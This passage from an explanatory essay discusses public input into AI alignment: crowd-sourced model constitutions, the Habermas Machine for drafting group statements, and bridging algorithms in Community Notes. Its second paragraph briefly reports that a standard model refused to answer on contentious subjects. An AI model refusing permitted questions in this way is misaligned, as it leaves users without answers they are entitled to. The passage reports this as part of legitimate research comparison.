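The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and abusive statements and, from the rest, kept those with high scores. They then merged similar ideas by hand and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers. About half of the resulting ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

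Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and religion. The two models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, the public's model tended to recast the matter in positive terms where the standard model refused to answer. These results suggest that public input need not make a model worse. They cannot show which principle reduced the bias, because the constitutions differed in many ways.

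*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes these results but objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller opinion group from being outvoted, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If wheelchair users made up 5% of each group, a statement that harmed them could still score 0.9. The principle about disability survived because most other participants supported it too.

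Anthropic later added that principle to the constitution of its commercial model, Claude. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) instead has the public agree on broad goals and experts write the detailed rules for meeting them. Lay people then do not have to draft instructions for a model, but the experts have discretion wherever several rules could meet a goal.

Anyone can read a constitution, which is a clear advantage over a reward model fitted to thousands of pooled judgements, but it is harder to know how the constitution affects a model's behaviour. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a trained model follows any particular principle. In its tests, models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. A user who gets a strange answer therefore can't tell which principle caused it, or whether any did. They could rewrite a sentence of the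 constitution to try to change the answer, but would have to retrain the model to see the effect.

### A language model that drafts the agreement

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has already written. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*.

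Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule, picks a winner from the predicted rankings. Members then criticise the winning statement, the system drafts revisions, and the process repeats. The selection step is a form of virtual democracy, applied to texts instead of pantries. The Schulze method belongs to the majority-based family that Kahng and colleagues found vulnerable to prediction errors, but here members can reject a bad result.

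The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The advantage is modest, since 50% would mean no overall preference. The mediators were also ordinary participants, and a professional might have done better.

Members' views often moved closer together after the process. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population, a useful replication, though by the same team. Convergence isn't a success in itself, because it could come from members learning from one another's reasons or from a fluent statement making the majority's view sound like everyone's. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief can agree on a statement that repeats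 it.

Critics also object to the name, because Habermas wrote about people giving one another reasons and answering them, whereas the members here never speak to each other directly. For a group that has to live with a decision, the conversation may matter as much as the text it produces. But a written exchange suits people who would stay silent in a meeting, and it can involve more people than a human mediator has time for.

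A member can check the final statement line by line against their own opinion and criticism, which makes it easier to judge than a score. But neural networks write the drafts and predict the rankings, so nobody can trace why the system dropped one member's point and kept another's.

### When one side is right

All these systems favour statements that both sides accept, so they can leave out true statements that one side rejects. ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished, while about half of the notes on roughly 27,000 posts concerned soft news such as culture and lifestyle. If one side rejects a correct note because it embarrasses their party, the algorithm withholds it just as it would withhold propaganda. The post stays visible without the note, which helps whoever posted the false claim.

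In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the designers explain that they wanted notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful. They accept missing some good notes to avoid publishing bad ones, and the explainer *Community Notes by X* quotes them as valuing precision over recall. Readers are more likely to believe a correction if they know their own side has approved it. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that people in both parties trust displayed notes more than labels written by the platform. A majority rule would publish more notes, but it would also let the larger side publish incorrect ones.

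This is a good reason for X to be cautious about what it displays in its users' name, but it does not help someone who needs a correction in the first few hours of a rumour. Where accuracy is the aim and experts can establish the facts, a platform could publish their finding separately and use bridging to choose which explanation to show with it.

The Habermas Machine partly addresses this problem by letting members object before a statement is final. Tessler and colleagues report that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. A minority that is right would at least have its argument recorded, though the conclusion could still go against it. A statement vague enough for everyone to accept might also leave out the point they disagree about. Halpern and colleagues describe a related criticism of the Borda count, that rewarding broad acceptability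 can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

Leaving a question undecided also has different effects in different systems. X can wait for more ratings. A chatbot whose constitution omits a divisive subject still has to reply when someone raises it, so its other principles and earlier training determine the answer without any public vote. A hospital can't wait. Ruth, Omar and Lena each put a different patient first, so if the kidney went only to someone they all favoured, nobody would get it. They could instead require agreement across groups only for changes to the weights, and use the existing weights to decide each case. The hospital could then still allocate kidneys, but whoever set the first weights would have an advantage.
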